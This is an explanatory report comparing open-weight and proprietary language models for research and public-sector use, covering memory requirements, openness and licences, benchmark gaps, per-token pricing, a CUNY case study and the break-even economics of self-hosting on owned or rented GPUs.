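# Open-weight and proprietary language models in research and government: cost, access, reproducibility and privacy

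## What are open-weight and proprietary models, and how does one get to use them?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. The passage can be an instruction followed by a document, so the program can label a newspaper article by topic or summarise the replies to a public consultation. Researchers and public bodies now use language models for both tasks.

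Researchers and governments can get a model in two ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models private and sell access to them. Customers send in text and receive text back. These models are called proprietary, or closed. Other developers, including Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China and Amazon in the United States, publish the files that make up a model, and anyone with a large enough computer can run a copy. These models are called open-weight because the files contain the models' weights.

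### Weights, tokens and memory

Weights are the numbers a model learned in training. The developer starts with random numbers, feeds in trillions of words, and uses a training program to adjust the numbers gradually until the model predicts the next piece of text well. For a large model, this takes thousands of processors and weeks or months. Running the finished model takes far less computing. The computer loads the weights and calculates with them but does not change them, so the model learns nothing lasting from the documents a user sends it unless the company that runs it stores those documents and trains a later version on them.

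Language models process and generate text in pieces called tokens. A token is often a word or part of one. In English, 100 tokens are roughly 75 words, so a 1,000-word article is about 1,300 tokens. Companies that sell access to models bill by the token.

Memory mostly decides which machine can run which model. The work falls to a GPU, a processor first made for computer graphics, and the GPU needs the weights close at hand in its own fast memory. The space they take up follows from a short formula:

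memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers commonly store each of a model's weights in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 30 billion weights needs about 60 gigabytes (GB) of memory for the weights alone. At 8 bits it needs 30 GB, and at 4 bits 15 GB. Storing the weights in fewer bits is called quantisation, and it can reduce accuracy. The 16-bit version fits on an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory, and the 4-bit version fits on a good gaming card with 24 GB. The 8-bit version would fit on a 32 GB card, but with almost no room for the intermediate results the model stores for every token of text it processes. For long documents, or many documents at once, these results can take up many more gigabytes.

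The formula's estimates are reasonably close to the actual download sizes of Ergo, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion weights that Amazon released on 1 December 2026. The formula gives 550 GB at 4 bits, 1.1 terabytes (TB) at 8 and 2.2 TB at 16. TrustList's *Ergo launch*, an entry in a software directory, lists the actual sizes as 626 GB, 1.17 TB and 2.22 TB. The 4-bit estimate is the least accurate, about 12% too low, probably because 4-bit formats store extra scaling numbers and developers tend to leave the most sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of GPU memory, so even the smallest version of Ergo would fill nearly all of it.

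Ergo is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that much of it consists of separate blocks of weights, called experts, and that a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. It has 256 experts and uses eight per token, plus one that always runs. Only 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion weights are used for each token, so it runs much faster than its size suggests. The whole model still has to be in memory, because it may use any of the other experts for the next token.

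Most of the largest open-weight models share this design. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). At 8 bits per weight, the weights take up 2.8 TB, which would fill the memory of 35 H100s and leave no room for the text being processed. Anyone may download the model, but very few universities or ministries own a machine that can run it.

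### Four arrangements

Some companies therefore run open-weight models for paying customers. A user who wants to process text in bulk has four options. Two of them use an API, an interface that lets a program send text to a model on someone else's computers and get the answer back. In the other two, the user runs the model, which is called self-hosting.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who owns the machine | Where the text goes | What the user pays for |
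|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary API | The developer, sometimes with a cloud company as partner | The developer or a cloud company | To the company that runs the service | Tokens |
| Hosted open-weight model | The hosting company, and anyone else who downloads them | The hosting company or its cloud supplier | To the hosting company | Tokens |
| Self-hosting on rented GPUs | The user | A cloud company | To a rented machine that the user controls | Hours of GPU time, busy or idle |
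| Self-hosting on owned hardware | The user | The user | Nowhere: it stays on the user's own machines | Purchase, electricity, upkeep and staff |

The same model can be available in several ways. Millward (2026) reported in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that Amazon sells access to Ergo by the token on Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models, and that customers can also download the weights and run them on their own hardware. Ergo can therefore appear in any of the last three rows of the table. A model can also change rows. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 through its own apps and API, and promised the weights by 4 November (*Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). Until then, the model was, for practical purposes, proprietary.

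Switching from a commercial service to a model on a local server can take a programmer little work. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives a single command that starts the model on a local server with vLLM, a free program for running language models. The server accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's API, so a script that labels articles through a commercial service needs little more than a new address. Finding and maintaining the machine is harder. In a survey of 1,411 developers for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 27% named high infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, the most common answer, and 23% named the complexity of deployment.

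### Degrees of openness

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, set a strict standard for what a developer must publish so that others can run a model. They ask for the complete weights, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the model's architecture, and enough code to run it on any input and get the probability of every possible next token. They define a closed model as a system that takes in text, puts it through a hidden procedure and returns text. Besides the model itself, the procedure may include instructions that the provider adds to the user's own, filters on the output, or further models run in sequence. Someone who downloads weights gets only the model, without these additions.

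One cannot tell from a model's weights how the developer made them. People often call open-weight models "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of that term, also asks for information about the training data. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the information the definition asks for. Kimi K3.1 Pro is open-weight but not open source by this definition.

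A fully open model comes with its training data and training code as well as its weights. Olmo 3, from the American non-profit institute Ai2, is a current example. Ai2 also publishes checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training (Ai2, *Who gets to understand AI?*, 2026). Outside researchers used Olmo 3's data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of test questions in the training text can inflate a model's apparent progress. They could not have searched for these copies with only the final weights. Apertus, which a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers, is equally open.

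*Open and European language models* (2026), written for government buyers by the Dutch applied research organisation TNO, places models on five levels of openness, of which closed, open-weight and fully open are the most common. TNO also warns of "open washing", where a developer advertises the open parts of a model but withholds what a scientist or lawyer would need to see. The label also matters legally, because the EU's AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some of its duties under certain conditions.

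The licence sets out what a user may do with the files. Many developers use permissive software licences, chiefly MIT and Apache 2.0, which let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, including commercially, as long as they keep the copyright and licence notices. DeepSeek released its R1 model under MIT, and Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0. Other developers write their own terms. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, a threshold no university will reach. It also requires anyone who trains a new model on Llama's output and distributes it to put "Llama" in the name, which could well affect a research group that publishes a classifier trained on labels Llama produced. For Llama 4, Meta withheld the rights to its multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU. Kimi K3.1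 Pro and Ergo also have licences written by their developers, so a prospective user has to read the terms.

### The capability gap at the end of 2026

The best open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by about three months on the most recent broad measure and by six or seven months on some narrower ones.

The most careful estimate, though one of the older ones, comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took that day's best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on the index, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The method is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up even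 if it comes out ahead in only 5% of statistical resamples. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. By 1 September, according to Mozilla, the gap on the same index was five points.

Epoch AI gave two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Proprietary developers hold back some of their strongest models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests. In October, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its Intelligence Index so that 60% of it rests on private questions or held-out answers. The gap between the best proprietary model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46. The private questions may not explain the whole increase, because the firm also added harder tests at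 the same time.

Proprietary models have since improved. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Astra scored 5 points higher than its predecessor, which had scored 57 in October. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon followed at 60. Kimi, at 46, is 14 points behind Google's model and about 16 behind OpenAI's.

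The gap looks smaller when measured in time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a companion index from the same firm, built for comparisons over time, to measure how long ago a publicly available proprietary model first reached the score of today's best open-weight one. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights were released 29 days earlier. The lag measured this way grows daily until the next strong open-weight release reduces it. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. A three-month lag is consistent with a 16-point gap because the leading models have been improving so fast.

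The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities as of October 2026 and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a UK government institute's estimate of four to seven months for cyber capabilities.

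Figures that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo show how wide the gap between open-weight and proprietary models can be, and how much it varies by test. On DeepSWE, a public programming test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75.2. On GDPval-AA, which covers professional office work, Kimi scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 90.8. On Amazon's own collection of very long tasks, which it keeps out of training data, Ergo scored highest of the open-weight models with 20.5, while Fable 5.2 scored 72.6. Amazon designed and ran that last test and had an incentive to favor Ergo, so a result this unfavorable to Ergo is easier to believe. But long autonomous programming jobs are much harder than deciding whether a paragraph is about taxation, and a model that does worse on the first may not do worse on the second.

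The headline gap is also too optimistic for anyone who plans to self-host, because the leading open-weight models need so much memory that they require several servers or one very large one. In Mozilla's comparison from the late summer of 2026, the best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single GPU scored 23 points below. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer GPU match the frontier's performance within a year. A research group with one GPU can therefore expect to work with a model up to a year behind the best proprietary one.

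## What does it cost to pay for a model by the token?

Companies that sell access to a language model charge one price for the tokens a customer sends in and a higher price for the tokens the model writes in reply. Output usually costs three to five times as much as input, because a model can process a whole prompt at once but writes its answer one token at a time. Sellers quote both prices in dollars per million tokens.

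OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026, lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 for input and $40 for output. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at the same prices. Both companies charged $10 and $50 for the previous version. Their small models for simple work in bulk, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, cost one-eightieth as much, at $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output. DeepSeek also sells access to its own open-weight models. Its *Models & Pricing* lists the smaller V4 Flash at $0.22 for input and $0.66 for output, and the larger V4 Pro at $0.66 and $1.98. Both models cost twice as much during Beijing office hours, so a university in New York can avoid the peak rate by using them during its own working day.

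### Reasoning tokens, caching and batches

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and customers pay for these reasoning tokens as output. OpenAI charges for them even though API users cannot see them, according to its *Reasoning models*. Google includes them in its output price. OpenRouter, a service that passes each query to one of several companies hosting the same model, also charges for them as output on open-weight models, according to its *Reasoning Tokens*. A one-word label can therefore cost as much as a page of text. DeepSeek's V4 models reason by default, so a user who wants to pay only for the label has to turn reasoning off.

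Two discounts matter for bulk work, and the first is prompt caching. A labelling job sends the same instructions with every text, and a codebook with definitions and examples can easily be longer than the text itself. With prompt caching, the seller keeps the model's intermediate results for the instructions and reuses them for the next text. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store a passage for five minutes. Each reuse then costs 10% of the input price on most of its models and 2.5% on Fable 5.2. For reuse, OpenAI charges 5% of the input price on Astra, and DeepSeek charges about 3%. The cache only works for the unchanged beginning of a prompt, so the instructions have to come before the text.

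The other discount is for batch processing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all charge half price if the customer submits requests together and waits for the answers, usually for up to a day. Researchers who label an archive rarely need an answer within seconds, so they can nearly always use this discount. Anthropic lets customers combine the batch and caching discounts.

OpenAI and Anthropic charge 10% more on recent models for processing in a particular region, which a public body may need. Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token when a prompt is longer than 100,000 tokens, so it is much less economical for summarising very long files.

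### The bill for 100,000 texts

The cost of a labelling job, before discounts, is:

cost = number of texts × (tokens in × input price + tokens out × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

Suppose a researcher uses a model to label 100,000 newspaper articles of about 1,000 words, or 1,300 tokens, each. The instructions add 1,700 tokens per article, and the model replies with a label and a justification that together take 50 tokens. The job then needs 300 million input tokens and 5 million output tokens. With Fable 5.2, the input costs $2,400 and the output $200, for a total of $2,600.

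| Model | Type | List price | With discounts | List price, with 1,000 reasoning tokens per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Flagship proprietary | $2,600 | $637 | $6,600 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Cheap proprietary | $32.50 | $8.60 | $82.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Hosted open-weight, small | $69 | $33 | $135 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hosted open-weight, large | $208 | $99 | $406 |

The discounted bills assume that the instructions are already cached for every request. For the Claude models, they also include the batch discount. DeepSeek's price list has no batch discount, but the DeepSeek figures already use off-peak prices. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Luna have the same list prices as the two Claude models, so the same number of tokens would cost the same before discounts.

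The number of tokens would differ somewhat, because each developer splits text differently. According to Anthropic, Claude models since version 4.7 produce about 30% more tokens from the same text than older Claude models. If Haiku uses 30% more input tokens per article than the estimated 3,000, the bill rises from $32.50 to about $42. It is safer to run a hundred articles first and read the token counts off the bill.

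The cheapest model here, Haiku, is proprietary and costs less than half as much as V4 Flash at list price. The price gap between Anthropic's two models is far wider than the gap between its flagship and either DeepSeek model. Most of the variation in price therefore comes from the size of the model, and a buyer who asks only whether open-weight models are cheaper than proprietary ones will miss it.

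For a job of this size, the difference in price between Haiku and V4 Flash is $37, less than an hour of most researchers' time costs, so price is a poor reason to choose between them. Price matters much more if the task needs a large model or the team has to repeat the job. A team that revises its codebook and relabels the whole archive five times pays $13,000 for Fable at list price and $1,040 for V4 Pro.

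### A university with 225,000 students

The City University of New York (CUNY) has about 225,000 degree-seeking students on 25 campuses. The CUNY AI Lab provides language models for students, faculty and staff, and runs nearly all of its applications on open-weight models. The lab buys access to the models through Amazon Bedrock, Cloudflare and OpenRouter instead of running them on its own machines.

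In July 2026 the lab compared prices per million output tokens. Four leading proprietary models cost from $12 (Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro) to $30 (OpenAI's GPT-5.5). The open-weight models the lab uses cost from $0.87 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) to $4.40 (two versions of GLM, a model family from the Chinese company Z.ai).

If each CUNY student generated 100,000 output tokens a year, or about 75,000 words, the output alone would cost $270,000 to $675,000 with the proprietary models and $20,000 to $99,000 with the open-weight ones. The lab has a fixed budget and cannot know in advance how much people will use its tools, so a low price per token lets it admit more users. The lab also says it uses open-weight models because it does not want to depend on a single AI company and can change hosting companies without changing the model, and because CUNY has a long history with free textbooks and open-source software.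 One of the lab's applications still uses Claude, but the lab plans to move it to open weights after finishing the procurement process.

The comparison is less favourable to open-weight models than it looks, for two reasons. The lab compared its models only with the proprietary flagships, although cheaper proprietary models were available. OpenAI's *Pricing*, from September, lists the older GPT-5 nano at $0.40 per million output tokens, less than half the price CUNY listed for DeepSeek. DeepSeek has also since raised its prices, so V4 Pro now costs at least $1.98 on the company's own service. The lab's focus on output prices makes sense for chat and essay feedback but not for labelling, where nearly all the tokens are input. In the example above, output makes up only 8% of Fable's bill.

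The lab also compared quality. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, its best open-weight model scored 91.2 and the best proprietary one 94.3. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of real programming tasks, the same open-weight model scored 62.1, ahead of GPT-5.5 and about seven points behind Claude Opus 4.8. The lab acknowledges that no benchmark yet measures how useful a model is across the full range of university work.

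### Are buyers of proprietary models overpaying?

CUNY reasoned that open-weight models are nearly as good as proprietary ones and much cheaper. If that is true in general, most buyers have been wasting money. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates how much. It combines daily figures on prices and token use from OpenRouter for May to September 2025 with each model's benchmark scores.

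Proprietary models accounted for about 80% of the tokens processed and about 96% of the revenue. Weighted by use, the input price at each model's cheapest host was $1.86 per million tokens for proprietary models and $0.23 for open-weight models, or 87% less. Open-weight models averaged 89.6% of the proprietary models' score on GPQA. The average time for an open-weight model to match the best proprietary score on that test fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks a year later.

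To see whether price and scores could explain the buyers' choices, Nagle and Yue fitted this equation to models in use in July 2025:

log(tokens used) = a × log(price) + b × benchmark scores + c × open + error

Here "open" marks whether the weights are public. The estimates of c ranged from about −1.0 to −2.1, so open-weight models were used 63% to 88% less than proprietary models with the same price and scores. This result was no longer statistically significant in versions of the equation that let the effect of benchmark scores differ between open and proprietary models. The sample was also small, between 82 and 264 models depending on the benchmarks.

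Nagle and Yue estimated the savings with a simulation. For each week of the summer and each proprietary model, they looked for an open-weight model that cost less and scored higher on a benchmark. If they found one, they moved all of the proprietary model's tokens to it. Qwen 235B, for example, scored 0.75 on GPQA and cost $0.18 per million tokens, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.67 and cost $2.00. Spending fell by 57% to 80%, depending on the benchmark and on how they picked the replacement, with a median of 70.6%. They applied that median to an estimated $35.1 billion for the whole market in 2025 and got possible savings of $24.8 billion a year. Other assumptions gave between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion.

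### Are the models interchangeable?

If a proprietary model answers 80% of the questions correctly, a model with 90% of its score answers 72% correctly and makes 40% more mistakes. The $24.8 billion estimate does not depend on the 90% figure, because the simulation only moves tokens to models with higher scores. But it assumes that a model with a higher score on one benchmark can do whatever the buyer was using the original model for.

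There is good evidence against that assumption. In CUNY's comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro were close on two tests, with DeepSeek about four points behind on GPQA and one point ahead on SWE-bench Pro. But in results listed by Mozilla, Gemini found 89% and DeepSeek 41% when the task was to find several separate facts in a text of a million tokens. This difference matters to someone searching a ministry's archive, though not to someone labelling single paragraphs.

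The simulation also keeps the number of tokens fixed when it switches models. Several of the open-weight models that Nagle and Yue name as better and cheaper, such as DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, are reasoning models, and some of the proprietary models they would replace, such as GPT-4o mini, are not. If the new model writes three times as much output at a price 70% lower, the buyer saves only 10% on output. The simulation also applies the full price to all input, with no discount for caching.

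Some of the savings have little to do with open weights. Nagle and Yue point out that many buyers could also have saved money by switching to a newer, cheaper proprietary model. When they simulated the reverse switch, moving users of open-weight models to the cheapest proprietary model that was at least as good, total market costs rose by only $350 million to $1.23 billion. This is consistent with the cost comparison for 100,000 texts, in which a small proprietary model was the cheapest.

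The market total of $35.1 billion is also rough, because it is projected from a survey-based estimate for the first half of the year. OpenRouter handles around 1% of the market or less. Nagle and Yue argue that their estimate is, if anything, too low, because people who choose OpenRouter are unusually willing to switch models. They may be right about that, but it doesn't fix the benchmark and token problems.

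Nagle and Yue list many possible reasons why buyers paid more, but say that their data cannot separate them. Some are sensible. A company that has tuned its prompts to one model has to redo and retest them for another, and Nagle told Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, that the $25 billion does not include this switching cost. A large vendor also gives buyers someone to hold responsible when things go wrong. Other reasons are closer to mistakes. Buyers may not notice new models, may choose a famous brand to be safe, or may believe that an open-weight model will make their data public.

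Interviews from the following year suggest that open-weight models face practical obstacles. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, the technology chief of the security company Tanium told Kulp (2026) that an open-weight model matched proprietary ones on some tasks. Her company still had to decide how to govern its use, and she did not know whether the company should offer Chinese models to customers. In Mozilla's developer survey, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than proprietary ones, a gap Mozilla attributes to poor tooling. Mozilla also notes that proprietary services come with standard security and health-privacy certifications, which a hospital or government office may need before it considers price.

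Nagle and Yue's data are good evidence that buyers cared about more than price and benchmark scores. Much of the $25 billion may have been spent on things buyers had reason to want, so the data are only weak evidence that it was wasted.

### Usage a year later

OpenRouter's customers have since moved towards open-weight models. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models by tokens were open-weight, according to Mozilla, and seven of them came from China. On 3 August DeepSeek overtook Google, which had led for 51 weeks, in weekly requests. In an undated post, *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz puts the open-weight share at 69.1% of the tokens that could be classified, compared with Nagle and Yue's average of about 20% for the summer of 2025.

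Because open-weight models cost less per token, a 69% share of tokens would bring in only about 22% of the revenue at the average prices of 2025. The shift toward these models suggests that some buyers had been slow to notice cheaper models or slow to switch, as Nagle and Yue suspected, though open-weight models also improved a great deal over the year.

Outside OpenRouter the change looks much smaller. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the expense platform Ramp, told Kulp in August 2026 that business spending on open-weight models was growing at a "marginal but meaningful" rate, but not enough to threaten the leading proprietary companies. OpenRouter's figures leave out organisations that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud company, and anyone who subscribes to a chatbot or runs an open-weight model on their own machines. Most universities and ministries probably belong to one of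 these groups. Even CUNY's use is only partly counted, because the lab also sends requests through Amazon and Cloudflare.

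## When is it cheaper to run a model on hardware one controls?

Running a model on one's own hardware is cheaper than using an API when a team processes enough texts to make up for the price of the machine. API users pay only for the texts they process. A team that hosts its own model pays for the machine even when it is idle, but very little for each extra text, so its cost per text falls as the number of texts rises. The break-even point is the time or volume at which self-hosting has cost as much as buying the same work through an API.

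Estimates of the break-even point vary widely, depending on the volume of work and the price of the API being replaced. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) gives both four days and 24 years for the same $2,000 graphics card. The four-day estimate assumes 30 million tokens a day and an expensive API as the alternative, while the 24-year estimate assumes one million tokens a day and a cheap API.

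### The break-even formula

Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, compare two running totals:

cost of self-hosting after t months = hardware + monthly electricity × t

cost of the API after t months = monthly API bill × t

The two are equal when:

t = hardware ÷ (monthly API bill − monthly electricity)

The hardware cost is the number of GPUs times the price of each. The electricity cost is their power draw times the hours they run times the price per kilowatt-hour. The API bill is what a company would have charged for all the tokens the machine can produce in a month.

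They find that a graphics card can pay for itself in 2.5 months, and the calculation is easy to reproduce. They run Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 30 billion weights, on an RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, which they price at $2,000. It produces 180 tokens a second for eight hours every working day, or 114 million tokens a month. They treat a third of these as input and two-thirds as output. OpenAI then charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5, so the same work would have cost $47.50 for input and $760 for output, or about $808 a month. The card draws 575 watts, which costs about $15 a month at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. Using the card instead of GPT-5 therefore saves about $792 a month, which recovers the $2,000 in 2.5 months.

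Pan and colleagues say they assume 20 working days a month, but the figure of 114 million tokens requires 22. With 20 days the answer is 2.8 months, so the error hardly matters.

They did the same for nine open-weight models and five proprietary ones. The largest open-weight model, Kimi K2, needs sixteen A100 data-centre GPUs, which cost $240,000 in total. It takes 69 months to break even against GPT-5, at $15 per million tokens, and about nine months against Claude 4 Opus, at $75. Sixty-nine months is a long time to keep using one model. A university that had bought those GPUs for Kimi K2 could not use them to run Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out little more than a year after the analysis. The newer model needs about 1,400 GB for its weights even at 4 bits, and the sixteen GPUs have a total of 1,280 GB of memory.

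### Smaller volumes and cheaper APIs

The 2.5-month break-even time depends on a team using 114 million tokens every month, or roughly 85 million words. Pan and colleagues recommend small models such as Qwen3-30B to firms that use fewer than 10 million tokens a month, saying they can break even in 0.3 to 3 months. But those times come from their results for 95 to 127 million tokens a month. At 10 million, the GPT-5 bill is $71 a month, so the card takes 29 months to pay for itself.

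The break-even time also depends on the mix of input and output tokens, because input tokens are cheaper. The earlier job of labelling 100,000 newspaper articles used 60 input tokens for every output token. With that mix, 114 million tokens of GPT-5 cost $159 instead of $808, and the break-even time rises to 14 months.

GPT-5 is also an expensive alternative to a 30-billion-parameter model. A hosted open-weight model is a closer substitute, so comparing against its price is a better way to test whether owning the machine saves money. The table uses the prices given earlier for DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. It still assumes that two-thirds of the tokens are output, except in the labelling row.

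| Work per month | API it replaces | Monthly API bill | Break-even with a $2,000 card | Break-even with a $5,000 card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 114 million tokens | GPT-5 | $808 | 2.5 months | 6 months |
| 10 million tokens | GPT-5 | $71 | 29 months | 72 months |
| 114 million tokens of labelling | GPT-5 | $159 | 14 months | 35 months |
| 114 million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Flash | $59 | 46 months | 115 months |
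| 114 million tokens | GPT-6 Luna | $42 | 75 months | 188 months |

A researcher who labels 10 million tokens a month with V4 Flash pays $2.27. No graphics card can compete with that.

The last column is included because the card Pan and colleagues priced at $2,000 now costs two and a half times as much, according to *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000* (Tom's Hardware). Graphics card prices rose 35% in three months, according to *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (TechSpot, 2026). In August, *GPU prices keep surging in 2026* (Bendle, 2026) attributed the increases to the rising cost of video memory and a lack of discounts. In November, *GeForce RTX 50 GPUs Tipped For Big Price Hikes This Month* (Leong, 2026) reported that Nvidia was likely to add up to $500 to its list prices. The shorter break-even times still apply to teams that bought a card before these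 increases, but the last column applies to teams deciding now.

### Staff, electricity and upkeep

Pan and colleagues mention servers, storage and networking as costs, but their formula only includes the GPUs. They leave staffing and maintenance to future work. A team that already has a suitable desktop computer can ignore some of these costs, but it still has to account for the time someone spends installing the model, updating the software and diagnosing outages.

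Staff time goes into the formula next to electricity:

t = hardware ÷ (monthly API bill − monthly electricity − monthly staff cost)

In the best case for the card, with 114 million tokens and GPT-5 prices, it saves $792 a month. If a technician costs $50 an hour, about 16 hours of work a month cancels that saving. At 10 million tokens the card saves about $70 a month, which an hour and a half of work cancels. If staff time costs more than the card saves, the card never breaks even, however cheap it was.

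Electricity adds much less to the cost. Knoop and Holtmann measured power draw on three Nvidia gaming cards. With short prompts and many requests at once, an RTX 5090 running a small model used 12.6 watt-hours per million output tokens, which costs about 0.15 cents at their rate of $0.12 per kilowatt-hour. With prompts of 32,000 tokens, it used 1,146 watt-hours, which costs about 14 cents. The rest of the computer and the cooling add another 20% to 40%, and European organisations pay about $0.27 per kilowatt-hour on average. Even so, electricity costs little compared with an API price of $10 per million tokens, and is significant only compared with the prices of the cheapest APIs.

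Surveys also suggest that upkeep is the harder part. In Mozilla's developer survey, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. SlashData, which ran the survey, reports in *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* that among professional developers who used closed models, 54% at small businesses and 73% at large enterprises ran them in production. For open models, the shares were 53% and 57%. SlashData blames poor tooling, arguing that large enterprises would have got further with open models too if money or expertise were the obstacle.

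That conclusion is plausible, but large companies may also have less reason to put an open model into production because they can more easily negotiate a contract with a proprietary vendor. Mozilla provides better evidence by comparing the reasons developers gave for abandoning open models with the complaints of developers who still used them. The two groups mentioned cost and compliance about equally often, but those who had left complained more about operating the models. Across all respondents, 24% named maintenance and updates as a challenge, 22% named a lack of specialised support, and 17% said the models were not good enough. The questions were about open models in general, so some respondents probably used hosted ones, and few were labelling archives. Still, the problems would be familiar to a research group that relies on one doctoral student to run its server.

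### Why an idle GPU is expensive

Renting a GPU by the hour avoids the purchase price, but the meter runs whether or not the GPU has work. The cost then depends on utilisation, the share of the machine's possible output that the user actually gets. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, gives the formula:

cost per million tokens = hourly GPU price × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second achieved)

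Only output tokens count here. The "achieved" is important, because a GPU produces few tokens per second when few people ask it for anything.

A GPU also works much more efficiently on many texts at once. To produce a token, it has to read the model's weights from memory, which takes most of the time when it processes a single text. It can then apply those weights to dozens of texts in the same pass with little added delay. Programs such as vLLM group requests this way automatically when enough are waiting.

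Patil measured the effect in 42 runs on Nvidia H100s, using three open-weight models at two levels of precision. Each run used one of seven request rates, from 1 to 200 a second, and each request had 512 tokens of random input and 256 tokens of output. Microsoft Azure charged $6.98 an hour per GPU. Costs ranged from $0.21 per million output tokens, for Qwen3-30B at 8 bits under heavy load, to $15.25, for the older Mixtral 8x7B at 16 bits and one request a second.

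Part of that gap has nothing to do with utilisation, since Mixtral needed two GPUs and Qwen only one. For a single model at a single precision, the cost at one request a second was between 17.5 and 36.3 times the cost at full load. These are the figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, at 16 bits:

| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens | Median wait for the first token |
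|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 | 0.04 seconds |
| 10 | $0.79 | 0.05 seconds |
| 25 | $0.37 | 0.11 seconds |
| 50 | $0.32 | 0.42 seconds |
| 100 | $0.31 | 2.6 seconds |

At one request a second, the GPU produced about 255 tokens a second, because the requests needed no more than that. At full load it produced 6,238 tokens a second. The formula gives $7.60 at the lower rate and $0.31 at the higher one.

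When Patil repeated the tests on A100s, an older GPU that rents for $3.67 an hour, the spread was smaller but still 7- to 11-fold. Renting more GPUs than the model needs also wastes money. Mixtral ran a third faster on four A100s than on two, but each token cost 50% more.

Patil is partly right to criticise Pan and colleagues for assuming full utilisation, since few offices keep a card busy eight hours a day. But 180 tokens a second is also far less than an RTX 5090 can produce when it works on many requests at once. When Knoop and Holtmann sent 64 parallel requests to gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, the same type of card produced 4,844 tokens a second. Pan and colleagues therefore probably overestimate a typical office's workload and underestimate the card's capacity. A team with a very large archive could break even against GPT-5 sooner than Pan and colleagues calculate.

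### Chatbots and queues

One request a second is 86,400 requests a day, far more than an office chatbot gets. Suppose 50 people each ask it 20 questions a day, and the questions and answers are as long as Patil's requests. The model then writes 256,000 tokens a day, which an H100 running Llama at full load could produce in 41 seconds. But the H100 has to stay on all day because nobody knows when the next question will come.

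Renting the H100 for eight hours costs $56, or $218 per million output tokens. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the most expensive models on the market, would answer the same 1,000 questions for about $14, including input tokens. Claude Haiku 5.5 would answer them for 18 cents. To justify renting a GPU for a chatbot like this, an office needs either many more users or a reason other than cost. The need for more users is one argument for sharing a platform between departments.

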